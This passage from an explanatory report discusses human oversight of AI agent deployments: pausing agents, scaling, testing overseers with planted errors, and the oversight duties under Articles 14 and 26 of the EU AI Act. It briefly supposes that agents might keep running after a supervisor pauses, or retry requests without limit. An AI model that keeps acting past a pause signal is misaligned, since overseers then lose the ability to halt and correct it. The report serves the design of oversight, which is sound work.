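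Pausing has its own risks. Reid and colleagues warn that when a supervisor agent stops, the agents it started may keep running, so the pause signal has to reach them too. Each agent also needs a safe stopping point, since a half-finished database change can be worse than a complete one. Jarmak notes that unrestricted retries add load when capacity has already fallen. Agents that repeat a request whenever nobody answers would add to the queue that the pause is meant to shorten.

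### Revising the plan as the deployment grows

At 80 percent utilization, the mix with three overseers reaches its limit at 121 agents, so it isn't a permanent solution. It would be safer for the company to add 20 agents at a time, then plant a round of errors and recount exceptions by cause after each step. If exceptions per agent rise after a step, the units are probably interfering with one another, and the company should fix the boundaries between them before adding more agents.

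Jarmak would widen agents' authority one class of action at a time and would not count success in one class as evidence for another. A good record with test files is therefore weak evidence that agents should be allowed to change access rights.

The deployment can also change without growing. Reid and colleagues point out that when a customer or supplier starts using an agent, the company's own agents begin to deal with an agent the company doesn't control. For example, customers of the accounting program might let their agents file support requests. The company can't pause those agents or read their records, so it should repeat the classification even if it still has 120 agents of its own.

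### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI, and it has a specific rule on human oversight for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text of that rule, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. They must enable overseers, as appropriate, to:

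- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware that people tend to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. The organization remains free to organize its own resources. Neither article requires a person to approve every action, although two people must normally confirm an identification made by a remote biometric system.

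These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. Older guidance often gives August 2026. Systems in use before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. A company that keeps giving its agents new tools and powers may lose the exemption.

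Most of the software company's agents would probably fall outside the rules, because writing and testing an accounting program is not in itself a listed use. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists the eight areas in Annex III, which include employment, essential services and critical infrastructure. It adds that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, and human involvement does not take it out of that class. Hogan Lovells, another law firm, warns that general-purpose agents could count as high-risk if their documentation does not consistently exclude high-risk uses.

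The three deployments would therefore need separate legal checks. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. Customer-service agents could move from the first kind of system to the second if they began deciding who gets credit. Agents that run critical infrastructure are more likely to be covered from the start.

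For a system that is covered, each strategy can contribute to compliance, but none is sufficient alone.

| Strategy | How it can help | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Slack | Leaves overseers time for risky cases, while they can still reverse the rest | Nobody can reverse an irreversible action afterwards |
| Self-contained units | Give one person the knowledge and authority to intervene | Someone must still be able to stop a fault that crosses units |
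| Information systems | Help people monitor the agents and interpret their output | A persuasive summary can increase over-reliance, and an automated check is not a person |
| Lateral links and supervisor agents | Let agents correct routine faults quickly | People must still be able to follow and override what the agents settle |
| More overseers | Shorten the wait for a decision | They need training, authority and support, not only a login |

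Lawyers have not settled how far a company may replace approval with monitoring. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* argues that real monitoring can protect people better than a person who approves everything automatically, since Article 14 requires effective oversight, not just a person's presence. That would favor the mix over adding more approvers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that Article 14 assumes people can follow an agent's behavior in real time and halt or reverse it, which is often untrue. Besanson reads Article 14 more strictly than its text, holding that oversight fails in substance if the expected wait for review is longer than the time in which an action can be undone.

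Chains of agents are the hardest case, because no person sees most of the intermediate results. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) leaves open whether later audits or general supervision can satisfy Article 14, or whether the EU would have to amend it. The technical standard meant to detail the article was still unfinished in April 2026, and nobody had validated a method for judging whether oversight keeps pace with risk along a whole chain. Mitchell and colleagues add that such frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can at each decision. According to the IAPP, many companies have only an organizational chart as evidence of oversight. Results from testing overseers with planted errors under their normal workload would be much better evidence.
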